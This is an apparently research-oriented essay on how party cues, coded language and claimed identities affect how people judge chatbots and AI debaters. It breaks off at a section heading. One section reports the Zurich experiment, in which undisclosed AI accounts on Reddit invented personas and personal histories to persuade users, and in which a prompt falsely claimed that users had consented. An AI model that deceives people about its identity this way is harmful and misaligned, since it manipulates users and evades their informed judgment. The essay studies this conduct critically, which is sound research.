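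When a chatbot correctly called a true headline true, participants' trust rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. It rose only negligibly more if the chatbot shared the participant's politics. Politics mattered more when a true headline was bad news for the participant's side. In those cases, a chatbot that participants saw as politically distant raised their trust less than one they saw as moderately distant. For false headlines, the chatbot's perceived politics made no difference.

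This pattern is consistent with a mismatch hurting a chatbot and a match helping it little or not at all. The evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison would provide, because participants judged for themselves how politically distant a chatbot was. Fact-checking also differs from a value debate, since a headline is true or false and both chatbots cited professional fact-checkers where they could.

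People nevertheless preferred a chatbot from their own side. When He and colleagues let another 293 people choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives the right-leaning one. A reputation for sharing users' politics may therefore help a company attract them, even if it hardly makes its model more persuasive.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reactions to Grok's fact-checks split by party when participants knew that Grok had written them, whereas reactions to Perplexity's did not. The split could come from Democrats trusting Grok less, Republicans trusting it more, or both. The experiment shows that the effect of naming a model depends on the model, so a result for one may not apply to another.

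DiGiuseppe and Robison could fill the gap with materials they already have, by showing Republicans the text written for Democrats and the reverse. Each of their groups had about 536 people, and the comparison between the strong warning and no warning had a standard error of 0.086 points. A new group of the same size would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about

2.8 × 0.086 ≈ 0.24 points,

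which is slightly smaller than the loss from the light warning. Detecting a gain half that size would take about four times as many people per group.

### One model on both sides, or two rival makers

If ChatGPT debates a copy of itself, a judge who distrusts ChatGPT will distrust both debaters. As long as she distrusts them equally, neither gets an advantage from its name. Her distrust can still change the verdict by making her rely more on what she already believed.

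Suppose a judge rates a licensing bill at 40 out of 100 before the debate and will vote for anything above 50. The debater in favour has the better arguments, which would move her up 32 points, while its opponent's would move her down 20. She ends at 52 and supports the bill. If seeing the model's name makes her discount both sides' arguments by 28%, they move her up 23 points and down 14.4, so she ends at 48.6 and rejects it. Hiding the name would therefore help the debater with the better arguments, even though the name reduced the effect of both sides' arguments by the same percentage.

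The assumption that a judge discounts both sides equally may not hold. A judge who thinks ChatGPT leans left might expect it to argue the conservative side half-heartedly, and make allowances for that. Or she might treat its conservative arguments as reluctant admissions, which would be a mistake if the researchers assigned the sides. No experiment has yet tested this by having one named model argue both sides of a debate.

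When the debaters come from different companies, their names can directly favour one side. Suppose GPT argues for the licence and Grok argues against it, and the judge associates only GPT with the other party. The strong warning reduced ChatGPT's influence on opinions by 0.34 points, or about 0.22 standard deviations. If judges' opinions after an otherwise even debate followed a bell curve centred on the midpoint, a loss of that size would cut GPT's share of such judges from 50% to about 41%. This is only a rough guide, because in the experiment ChatGPT had no opponent and was talking to people who disagreed with it.

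Debaters from rival companies could also attack each other's makers. Grok could mention Altman's donations to Democrats, and GPT could reply with Musk's politics. In a debate between copies of one model, such an attack would also apply to the attacker, so training would be less likely to favour it.

Having two makers therefore strengthens both the case for hiding names and the case for revealing them. An AI company has a stake in whether the government requires licences, so a judge might reasonably want to know whose model is speaking. Assigning sides stops the company from choosing what its model argues for, but a company that opposes licences could still train its model to defend them badly.

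Researchers could check for this without naming the models to the judge, by having the models swap sides in a second debate before a different judge. If the case for licences is weak only when one company's model makes it, the weakness probably comes from the model. Judges might still guess which model is which, though, and a judge who mistakes Gemini for Grok may discount its arguments.

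## Text studies of partisan vocabulary and coded language

A judge who sees no names can still guess a speaker's politics from its choice of words. Republican politicians in the United States tend to say "death tax" and Democrats "estate tax" for the tax on what people leave when they die. A debater can therefore sound like a Republican without mentioning the party.

A speaker's words may reveal its identity to readers without changing their verdict. Researchers have studied whether words reveal identity much more than whether they change verdicts.

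### Guessing a party from one phrase

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, studied speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2016. They split the text into two-word phrases and dropped procedural and very rare ones. That left about 508,000 distinct phrases, which 7,732 speakers had used a total of 287 million times.

They then imagined a neutral listener, who thinks at first that a speaker is equally likely to belong to either party. The listener knows how often each party uses every phrase, and hears just one. Partisanship is the probability that this listener can expect to assign to the speaker's true party. If a share *R* of Republicans' phrases and a share *D* of Democrats' phrases consist of a particular phrase, hearing it puts the chance that the speaker is a Republican at *R* / (*R* + *D*). Averaging over all phrases, according to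 how often each party uses them, gives

partisanship = ½ Σ *R* × *R* / (*R* + *D*) + ½ Σ *D* × *D* / (*R* + *D*).

The result is 50% if the parties talk identically and 100% if they share no phrases. The table applies the first step to some of the most partisan phrases in the study.

| Phrase | Congress | Uses per 100,000 phrases, Republicans | Uses per 100,000 phrases, Democrats | Listener's guess |
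|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax increase | 2007–2008 | 87 | 20 | 81% Republican |
| Natural gas | 2007–2008 | 77 | 20 | 79% Republican |
| American people | 2007–2008 | 230 | 278 | 55% Democrat |
| American people | 2015–2016 | 327 | 205 | 61% Republican |
| Climate change | 2015–2016 | 23 | 94 | 80% Democrat |
| Gun violence | 2015–2016 | 3 | 74 | 96% Democrat |

"American people" switched sides within eight years, so a list of partisan phrases can quickly become wrong.

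### Why simple counts exaggerate

The simplest estimate of partisanship, which puts each party's phrase counts directly into the formula, overstates how much the parties differ. Most phrases are rare, so one party will use many of them more often just by chance.

Suppose the parties talk identically and each of a thousand phrases occurs only twice. About half the phrases will come once from each party, while each of the rest will come twice from one party and so be counted as a perfect sign of that party. The formula then gives about 75%, although the true value is 50%.

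Gentzkow and colleagues showed that this happens in the real data by assigning speakers to parties at random, which should bring partisanship down to 50%, but the simple count stayed far above that. It also made past speech look more partisan than speech today.

They corrected the problem in two ways. The first method judged each speaker's phrases using only what everyone else had said, so that a speaker's own odd phrase could not count as evidence about itself. The second, which they preferred, treated a phrase as neutral unless there was enough data to show a party difference. It also adjusted for things like region, since Southerners may share phrases for reasons unrelated to party. When speakers were assigned to parties at random, both methods gave results close to 50%.

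The corrected figures show little change for over a century and then a sharp rise. After hearing a one-minute speech, the listener would on average assign a probability of 54% to the speaker's actual party in 1873–1875, 57% in 1989–1990 and 73% in 2007–2009. The rise came mostly from the parties using different words for the same topic, and less from their choosing different topics. A small minority of phrases accounted for most of the rise.

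Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün (2022), in *Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches*, found a similar rise with a model that sorted senators by their language without using their parties, with partisanship peaking around 2010 and then falling slightly. Hofmarcher, Vavra and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, present this approach as a replication. The replication makes it less likely that the rise is an artefact of the original method, but it uses the same Senate speeches.

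Gentzkow and colleagues aren't certain why the change came when it did, but they point to the 1994 election, when Republicans won Congress with help from the consultant Frank Luntz. Luntz learned which words focus groups liked by having them turn dials as they listened. Training an AI debater on judges' verdicts could similarly favor words that judges like, even if no one set out to find loaded words.

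### From one phrase to ten

A single phrase usually reveals little about a speaker's party, but weak signals can add up. A one-minute speech contained about 33 phrases. For all of them together to move a listener's guess from 50% to 73%, the average phrase on its own must have moved it to only about 51%.

Suppose each phrase is as informative as "American people" was in 2007–2008 and moves a guess from 50% to 55%. It multiplies the odds by 55/45, or about 1.22. Ten independent phrases that all point the same way multiply the odds by

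(55/45)¹⁰ ≈ 7.4,

which takes the listener to 7.4 / 8.4, or about 88%.

| Ten phrases, each worth 55% alone | Listener's confidence |
|---|---|
| Independent, all pointing to one party | 88% |
| Five pairs, where the second phrase always follows the first | 73% |
| Independent, seven pointing to one party and three to the other | 69% |
| The same phrase ten times, where the repeats add nothing | 55% |

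The phrases a speaker uses aren't independent of each other. Someone who has said "death tax" once will probably say it again, and may also say "tax relief" because both belong to the same talking points. The model used by Gentzkow and colleagues leaves out these links, so it probably overstates how much a long speech reveals about the speaker's party.

Real phrases don't all point to the same party either. If each one points to the speaker's true party 55% of the time, all ten will agree in only about three passages out of a thousand. On average, the listener will give the right party a probability of about 55%, rather than the 88% they would give it if all ten phrases pointed to it.

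A debater trained to win can depart from this average by choosing words that all point towards the judge's party, and it may need fewer than ten phrases. If "tax increase" and "natural gas" were independent, those two phrases alone would have made a listener in 2007–2008 about 94% sure that the speaker was Republican.

Unlike any human judge, the neutral listener knows how often each party says "natural gas". But a human judge understands whole sentences, so she is unlikely to confuse a speaker who wants to abolish the minimum wage with one who wants to double it, even though both say "minimum wage".

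### What language models infer from ordinary writing

Language models can also infer a writer's politics from text. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two models guess whether writers were Democrats or Republicans. The texts came from Debate.org and Reddit. Debate.org, a website where people argued opposite sides of a question, provided 22,265 texts by 3,511 users who had stated their party. For Reddit users, the researchers inferred party from the political forums where their comments were well received, then excluded those forums.

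The researchers scored the guesses with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, and perfect guessing would score 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.65 when guessing from everything a person wrote in one debate. On non-political Reddit writing, it scored 0.61 when guessing from a person's comments in a single forum and 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses across forums.

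Some of the most revealing words, such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", had no obvious connection to politics. Members of both parties used others, including "abortion" and "minimum wage", about equally often, so GPT-4o must have used the context. The people in the study had all shown their politics openly somewhere, which may make their views easier to infer than most people's. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

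Texts written to state a party's positions are easier to place politically. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026), a summary from the American Journal of Political Science, reports that models' estimates of parties' positions from their manifestos typically correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with expert surveys.

A debater could use this ability on the judge. If the judge can question the debaters, as in the COVID-19 debates, a model might guess her party from her questions and choose its vocabulary to match, although a few short questions reveal less about her than a hundred Reddit comments would.

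### Words that only some readers hear

Most people who follow American politics recognise "death tax" as a Republican phrase. Coded terms, which researchers often call dog whistles, are harder to notice because they work only on readers who know the code.

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) includes a glossary of 340 coded terms, or dogwhistles, with over 1,000 variants. Some only signal who the speaker is. For example, "wonder-working power" comes from a hymn and marks the speaker as an evangelical Christian to people who know the phrase. Others also change what the sentence means, as when a speaker says "inner city" to mean Black people.

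One example from Mendelsohn and colleagues is a 2019 speech in which Josh Hawley attacked a "cosmopolitan elite". They write that many listeners would take this as criticism of worldly people, while others recognise it as an attack on Jews. Listeners can't tell from the word alone which meaning a speaker intended, and this protects anyone who does intend to attack Jews.

People are not very good at spotting coded terms. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, tested 62 online workers on 100 sentences, half of which contained a coded term. The workers judged correctly whether a sentence contained one 67% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and picked the right meaning 47% of the time. The best model, Google's Gemini, reached 87% on the first task and 74% on the second after seeing a few examples. A judge might therefore miss a signal that an AI debater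 understands, though a signal she misses probably wouldn't sway her.

How well models identify the meaning of coded terms depends on what they are told. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, a much older model, for the hidden meanings of the terms in their glossary. It gave the right meaning in 8.5% of answers when it was given no hint, and in 54.3% when it was given a definition of dog whistles and told that the term had a secret meaning.

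Context also helps models define coded terms. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the slang of two extremist forums. One model defined 45% of terms from the misogynist forum Incels correctly when given only the term, and 90% when also given ten posts containing it. The best model scored 64% at recognising which words were in-group terms on the white supremacist forum Stormfront, compared with 80% on Incels.

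Finding new terms is much harder than explaining known ones. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether programs given some known dog whistles could find others in a large set of social media posts. Earlier methods scored around 5% or less, and the paper's own method, which used a language model, scored 2 to 20 points higher.

More recent tests still leave room for improvement:

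- Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Giving the models a guide to the ways people disguise meanings raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.8 percentage points over the best existing guide.
- *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) covers coded Chinese reviews, which are not political. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, and no model was best on every measure.
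- *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?* (2026) reports that prompts with coded terms were about four times as likely as openly toxic ones to draw harmful answers from models.

These tests mostly use hateful slang or deliberately coded terms, which differ from what a debater would probably say about AI licences. A phrase such as "Silicon Valley elites" is milder and much more common, so a detector would have more trouble distinguishing its use as a party cue from ordinary use.

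### Whether the words change a verdict

The best direct test of a coded phrase used "wonder-working power", which comes from a hymn. In 2006, the political scientist Bethany Albertson showed people a speech by a fictional candidate for Congress, adapted from one by George W. Bush. The versions differed only in the last sentence, which contained the hymn's phrase, an openly religious statement or no religious language. One sample was 402 Pentecostals, most of whom could be expected to know the hymn, and the other came from the general public. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

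| Audience and question | Coded phrase | Openly religious | Not religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentecostals, first impression | 3.94 | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| Pentecostals, likelihood of voting for him | 3.51 | 3.42 | 3.27 |
| General public, first impression | 3.61 | 3.44 | 3.66 |
| General public, likelihood of voting for him | 3.21 | 3.03 | 3.35 |

The coded phrase improved Pentecostals' impression of the candidate by about 12% of the scale. It hardly affected the general public's impression, while the open statement put off some members of the public. A debater facing a mixed panel of judges would have the same reason as the candidate to prefer coded language.

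The effect on votes was weaker. Among Pentecostals who knew the phrase, the difference in votes between the three versions fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). When Albertson included those who didn't know it, the difference was clearly not significant (*p* = 0.14). We would expect the effect to shrink in the larger group if the phrase works only on people who recognise it, but the evidence that a code wins votes is still weak. The experiment was also about a candidate, whereas a debate judge has to decide about a policy.

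Open appeals may sometimes work better than coded ones. *Replication Data for: When Do Voters Reward Overtly Religious Appeals?* (2023) describes formal models and a large online experiment on this question. The researchers argue that when politicians sensationalise the conflict between religious and secular people, religious voters reward open appeals more and coded ones less. A bitter partisan argument over AI might likewise make an open appeal to the judge's party more effective than a coded one.

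Experiments on racially coded language mostly measure attitudes. Bonikowski and Zhang, in *Populism as Dog-Whistle Politics*, found that attacks on elites can activate hostility towards minorities, which they think happens because politicians have so often combined such attacks with ethnic nationalism. An AI debater that complains about "Silicon Valley elites" could therefore stir up feelings unrelated to AI, perhaps without any developer intending it. The University of Washington's *How claims of anti-Christian bias can serve as racial dog whistles* (2024) describes research suggesting that talk of bias against Christians can signal loyalty to white people. That research shows what listeners infer about a speaker, but they might still reject the speaker's proposal.

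Framing experiments, which describe the same issue in different words, provide more evidence about policy opinions. Gentzkow and colleagues did not measure framing effects themselves, but they cite several experiments that found large ones, including on taxes. But framing can work without any identity signal. "Death tax" sounds Republican, and it also suggests that the government taxes everyone who dies, when the tax applies only to large estates.

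Testing the phrase on judges from both parties would help separate the two explanations. If the phrase persuades by how it describes the tax, it should turn both Democrats and Republicans against the tax. If it persuades by signalling the speaker's party, Republicans should move towards the speaker's side, while Democrats should either not move or move away.

Appeals to community and values had weak results in the British experiments with language models, which gives some reason to doubt that tailored wording helps much. But neither strategy was a test of partisan vocabulary. A debater could also replace a neutral phrase with a loaded one without dropping any facts from its argument.

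An opponent can point out coded language, but the results are uncertain. In the 1988 presidential campaign, George H. W. Bush's side attacked his opponent with an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man serving a life sentence for murder who had committed rape while on leave from prison. Critics soon called the appeal racist. In Congress, use of Horton's name then shifted from very conservative speakers to more liberal ones, and Mendelsohn and colleagues conclude that it stopped working as a dog whistle.

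*Countering Implicit Appeals* (2015) reports two experiments in which a candidate faced a racially coded attack. Calling the attack racial had mixed results, while giving a credible justification for the criticised behaviour worked more consistently. This suggests that an AI debater should explain why the safety test is worth its cost and spend less time objecting to the word "elites".

### When the partisan term is the accurate one

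Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most terms in their glossary also have innocent meanings, which may be more common than the coded ones. Antisemites use "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" as coded terms, but someone arguing about interest rates has to mention the Federal Reserve. Automatic detection would be most likely to make mistakes on such terms, especially if it relied on a word list.

Partisan vocabulary has the same problem. A debater on energy policy can't avoid "natural gas" just because Republicans say it more often, and one on global warming needs "climate change". Counting partisan phrases would make both debaters appear to signal an identity. Rewriting a debate in neutral language, an option discussed later, would have to keep these terms.

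Even a neutral term can signal a party. "Estate tax" is the name in American law, but Gentzkow and colleagues list it with "death tax" among well-known partisan phrases. A debater who uses the legal name to avoid taking sides may still sound like a Democrat to a Republican judge.

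## Identity claims made by covert AI accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts that claimed identities outright rather than hinting at them through coded language. The accounts posted on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, and did not disclose that language models wrote their comments. One account criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man".

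A user who posts an opinion on the forum plays a role much like a debate judge's, except that she starts by defending one side. Each direct reply from another user must challenge some part of her post, and she awards a "delta" to any comment that changes her view.

Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers launched 34 accounts. Within two weeks, 21 of them had received shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from other users. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only in March 2025, after it had ended. They argued that people had to be unaware of the AI for the results to show how persuasion works outside a laboratory.

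The moderators told users about the experiment in late April, in an announcement reprinted in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). They had already filed an ethics complaint. They objected, among other things, that the researchers had approval for arguments based on values but switched to personalised ones without consulting the university's ethics commission. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the study was valuable and the risks minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

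### Sixteen drafts for every comment

An anonymous summary of the study, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), survives and explains how the accounts chose what to post. A model first filtered out posts that required knowledge of recent events. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

- Generic: the models saw only the post.
- Personalised: the models also received the user's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of her earlier posts and comments.
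- Community-aligned: a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained further on comments that had won deltas, wrote the reply.

In every condition, the models wrote 16 candidate replies. An AI judge chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after an average delay of about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed the comments. Munger's *do not worry about ethical implications* quotes the plan for this review, which said the researchers would delete any comment that was ethically problematic or revealed that it was AI-generated.

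This procedure resembles training a debater against a model that predicts human verdicts. It also resembles the British experiments in which a second model picked the most promising of at least 12 replies. A tournament can greatly increase the use of a tactic that the AI judge only slightly prefers. Let *p* be the share of drafts that claim an identity, and *w* the chance that a draft with such a claim beats one without. If the drafts are independent, the share after one round is

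*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*.

With made-up values of 25% for *p* and 60% for *w*, the share rises to 29%, 33%, 37% and 42%. Actual training could raise the share much further, because the model would also learn from each winner. The Reddit accounts did not learn from their own results, but the community-aligned model had learned from other people's past successes.

The researchers also allowed invented identities. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a planned prompt that barred the models from lying about "facts and real events" but let them "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". So we can't tell from the comments how often models would invent a past if nobody had suggested it.

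A second instruction, which attracted more attention, falsely told a model that users had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". The prompt that 404 Media published was for the model that inferred users' traits, though later reports sometimes describe the line as an instruction to the Reddit accounts themselves. The part of the comment-writing prompt that Willison quotes contains no such line. The instruction may have made the profiling model more willing to guess a stranger's politics, but it is not known to have affected how the comments were written.

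### What the accounts said about themselves

Some of the invented identities were political. In a comment on immigration that Willison quotes, one account called itself "a center-right centrist who leans left on some issues". It added that its Hispanic wife's family had never voted Republican, yet nearly all of them favoured tight immigration control. The comment therefore combined an invented political identity with an invented family of unlikely messengers for that position.

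In a comment that appears in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, another account told a user that painting whole groups with broad strokes was "exactly what progressivism is supposed to fight against", then claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The comment appeals to a progressive reader's values and backs the appeal with a false job. The account that wrote as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter also posed as an unlikely messenger.

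Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts, to measure how common identity claims were. They separated adopting an identity (the account says who it is) from targeting one (the comment refers to the reader's identity or, in practice, someone else's). They also recorded the kind of authority each comment relied on.

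| What the comment does | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claims an identity for the account | 657 | 42.9% |
| Refers to the identity of the reader or others | 707 | 46.1% |
| Does either | 1,030 | 67.2% |
| Cites outside sources, such as laws or research | 1,146 | 74.8% |
| Appeals to personal experience | 991 | 64.7% |
| Appeals to formal training or expertise | 59 | 3.9% |

"Identity" in these figures covers race, gender, religion, nationality, age, profession, social class and past trauma as well as politics. The examples of targeting include comments about teenagers who seek mental health diagnoses and about American tourists in Europe, neither of which is necessarily about the reader. Jaidka and Ahmed give no separate figure for political identities, so 42.9% is an upper limit on how often the accounts claimed one, and the true share may be far lower.

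The counts also provide little evidence that the accounts paired their own identity with the reader's. Of the 1,030 comments that used at least one of the two tactics, 334 used both (657 + 707 − 1,030). We would expect about 303 if the tactics were unrelated. An account trying to pass as a member of the reader's group would often mention both identities, though it could also claim to be a conservative without pointing out that the reader was one.

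Appeals to personal experience were more common than identity claims. At least 334 comments cited personal experience without claiming an identity. A comment might say "I've seen this happen at work" without naming a profession or group. From a language model, this is as false as a claim to be a veteran, but a rule against identity claims might not cover it.

### How reliable the coding is

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled all the comments. To check the identity labels, Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 50 comments that the model had marked as containing identity content and 50 that it had not, and found no systematic errors. This suggests that the model made no gross mistakes, but the sample is too small to estimate the shares precisely. They validated the cognitive-bias labels much more thoroughly, and the high agreement they report between the model and two human annotators applies only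 to those labels.

Earlier studies of the same forum found that most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. People responded positively and negatively to the other person's view about equally often. The AI accounts nearly always invoked some authority, and 93.3% of their comments contained disagreement or correction, while 72.6% contained some agreement or concession.

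This comparison doesn't cover identity claims, so people on the forum may make them as often as the AI accounts did. Many comments on a forum about contested opinions begin "as a teacher" or "as an immigrant". The human figures also come from other threads. Jaidka and Ahmed want a comparison with human comments from the same threads, which would also remove differences in topic.

### Whether identity claims changed anyone's mind

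The accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is a success rate of 7.7%. The researchers reported much higher rates for the posts they analysed.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
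| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Much of the difference probably comes from deleted posts. The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts by the time they wrote the summary, but excluded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. Munger objects that deletion happened after the comment and could depend on it. If users who changed their minds tended to leave their posts up, the remaining posts would make the accounts look more persuasive than they were.

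Munger thinks the exclusion of deleted posts could explain the entire effect, but it probably doesn't. If the three conditions were equal in size, the 478 remaining posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if none of the 583 deleted posts had produced one, the rate over all 1,061 would be 6.6%, more than twice the human rate. But the accounts' advantage could have little to do with identity or AI. Munger points out that most people put less effort into a comment than a model can, and Willison notes that the accounts could invent helpful stories, which honest users could not do.

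A delta is also modest evidence of persuasion. In one exchange the researchers reproduce, a user awarded a delta to a comment that raised factors he had previously ignored. That may be far from switching sides, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

Knowing the reader's likely politics and other traits made little difference. The personalised comments did 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones, with a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. This small gain is in line with the British experiments, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of identity claims, because accounts in the other conditions seem to have made them too. Jaidka and Ahmed found identity claims in 42.9% of the comments, which is more than the personalised comments could account for if they made up a third of the total.

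The community-aligned model did only about half as well as the others, but this is weak evidence about whether it helps to sound like one of the group. The model learned the style of successful comments on a forum whose members hold all kinds of views, which is different from learning to sound like a conservative. It also relied on GPT-4o alone, while the other conditions used three models, so the choice of model could explain part of the gap.

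The archive doesn't record which model or condition produced each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed didn't test whether comments with identity claims won more deltas. That comparison would be a useful start. At a success rate of about 8%, comparing the 657 comments that claim an identity with the 875 that don't would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of

2.8 × √(0.08 × 0.92 × (1/657 + 1/875)) ≈ 0.04,

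or four percentage points, such as 10% against 6%. A gap would still not prove that the claims caused it. Accounts may have claimed identities more often on personal subjects, where users may also be more or less willing to reconsider. A better experiment would take finished comments, remove the identity claim from a random half, and show them to volunteers who had agreed to take part.

Such volunteers would have to know that some of the writers might be AI systems, which could weaken the claims. The researchers report that no user on Reddit raised this suspicion. That is weaker evidence that the disguise worked than it seems, because the moderators had to reassure users in their announcement that discussing fake AI accounts there would not break a forum rule.

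### What models do without an invented persona

Models behave quite differently in ordinary conversations. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They took the opening questions from Reddit posts about politics, mental health, marketing and general knowledge, and had a model play the user in 15 styles, from argumentative to emotional. In the main condition, the models had no instruction to persuade.

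Almost every reply still contained some persuasive technique, under a broad definition that includes ordinary reasoning and encouragement. The models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their replies, and in 75.9% of those on political questions. Only 22.6% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts did so. The human comments used negative emotion more often than the models' replies, by about 10 percentage points, and testimony from non-experts more often by about eight.

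When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, the models used even more logic and far more framing. The share of replies that invited users to reflect fell from about 21% to under 4%. A turn to personal testimony was not among the largest changes, but the instruction cast the models as experts at explaining complex information and did not give them a made-up personal history.

The Reddit accounts cited outside sources, as we would expect from models, but also appealed to personal experience, as people do. The obvious explanation for the appeals to experience is that the models were allowed to invent a persona, and the tournament may have strengthened the habit. The two studies can't establish this because they used different models, topics and categories. The audit's labels are also rough. Its annotating model could list at most three techniques per reply, so it may have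 missed a brief identity claim in a reply full of arguments. In a test, only 58% of its labels for AI replies matched those of human experts.

An experiment could settle the question by giving the same models the same posts, with and without permission to invent a persona, and saving all 16 drafts as well as the winner. The drafts would show how often each prompt leads to identity claims, and the winners would show whether the AI judge favours them. To apply to debate, the experiment should also include a prompt that neither permits nor forbids a persona, since a developer who tells a debater to win may not have considered whether it could invent one.

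## AI debate experiments with human judges who hold strong prior beliefs

On r/ChangeMyView, no one was assigned to answer the AI accounts' invented stories. In a debate, that is the opponent's job, so debate experiments might show whether an opponent is enough to protect a judge with strong loyalties. The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues comes closest to testing this with human judges. It compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, with no opponent.

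### Judges with opposing views on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half believed that COVID-19 was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Each judge said whether a claim (for example, that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones) was true or false, then answered again after three rounds of debate or consultancy. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant. The researchers obtained 448 usable sessions each of debate and consultancy.

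| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant overall and among mainstream judges, but not among sceptics (*p* = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. This difference is uncertain, since a direct test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs was not significant (*p* = 0.13).

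In the consultancy sessions, a single adviser often talked judges out of the right answer. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges who had started with the right one kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of all their consultancy sessions, but in only 8.6% of their debates.

Some of debate's advantage over consultancy may come from the selection of judges. All 68 judges took part in consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This selection doesn't explain why the chosen judges became more accurate between their first and second answers, but less careful judges might have improved less.

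The researchers had two language models label the argument tactics in the transcripts and counted a tactic only when both detected it. Debaters presented conflicting evidence on 67% of claims, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants. They encouraged critical thinking on 25% to 28% of claims and offered alternative explanations on 23% to 27%. Rapport, empathy and stories were rare. An identity appeal would probably have counted as building rapport, so these debaters seem to have made few.

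### AI judges with a political profile

Rahman and colleagues also ran the debates with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o profiles matching the human judges, including age, education, political stance and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a profile scored 69.8%, about the same as the human judges.

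The difference of 1.2 points doesn't show that tailoring an argument to the judge's politics is harmless. If each figure comes from about 448 debates, as in the human study, the margin of error is roughly five points either way. Both debaters also knew the profile, so if both appealed to the judge's politics, the appeals could have cancelled out, or changed many verdicts in each direction without affecting overall accuracy.

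These AI judges were also poor substitutes for the people they imitated. With a profile, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the matching human in 66.1% of debates, slightly less than the 67.9% it managed without one. Two judges who are right 70.1% and 78.5% of the time would agree in about

0.701 × 0.785 + 0.299 × 0.215 ≈ 61%

of cases even if their mistakes had nothing to do with each other.

### Why the COVID-19 results say little about party cues

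Researchers had checked the answers to the claims against scientific articles, so an honest debater could cite evidence for the truth. That isn't possible when the question is how much delay a safety test is worth. The researchers also gave the debaters sources to cite, including misinformation that supported the false answers, so even a debater on the wrong side had little need to mention a political party.

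GPT-4o followed a prompt and received no feedback from the verdicts, so it could not learn that a party cue wins. In the human study, the debaters also had to guess the judge's politics from her questions.

The published analysis gives no estimate of how judges' political stance affected their verdicts in debates. Its statistical model of consultancy accounts for whether a judge was liberal, moderate or conservative. The model of debate instead uses whether the judge lived in an urban, suburban or rural area, partly because an automated selection procedure favoured that variable.

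### A larger experiment on unfamiliar science

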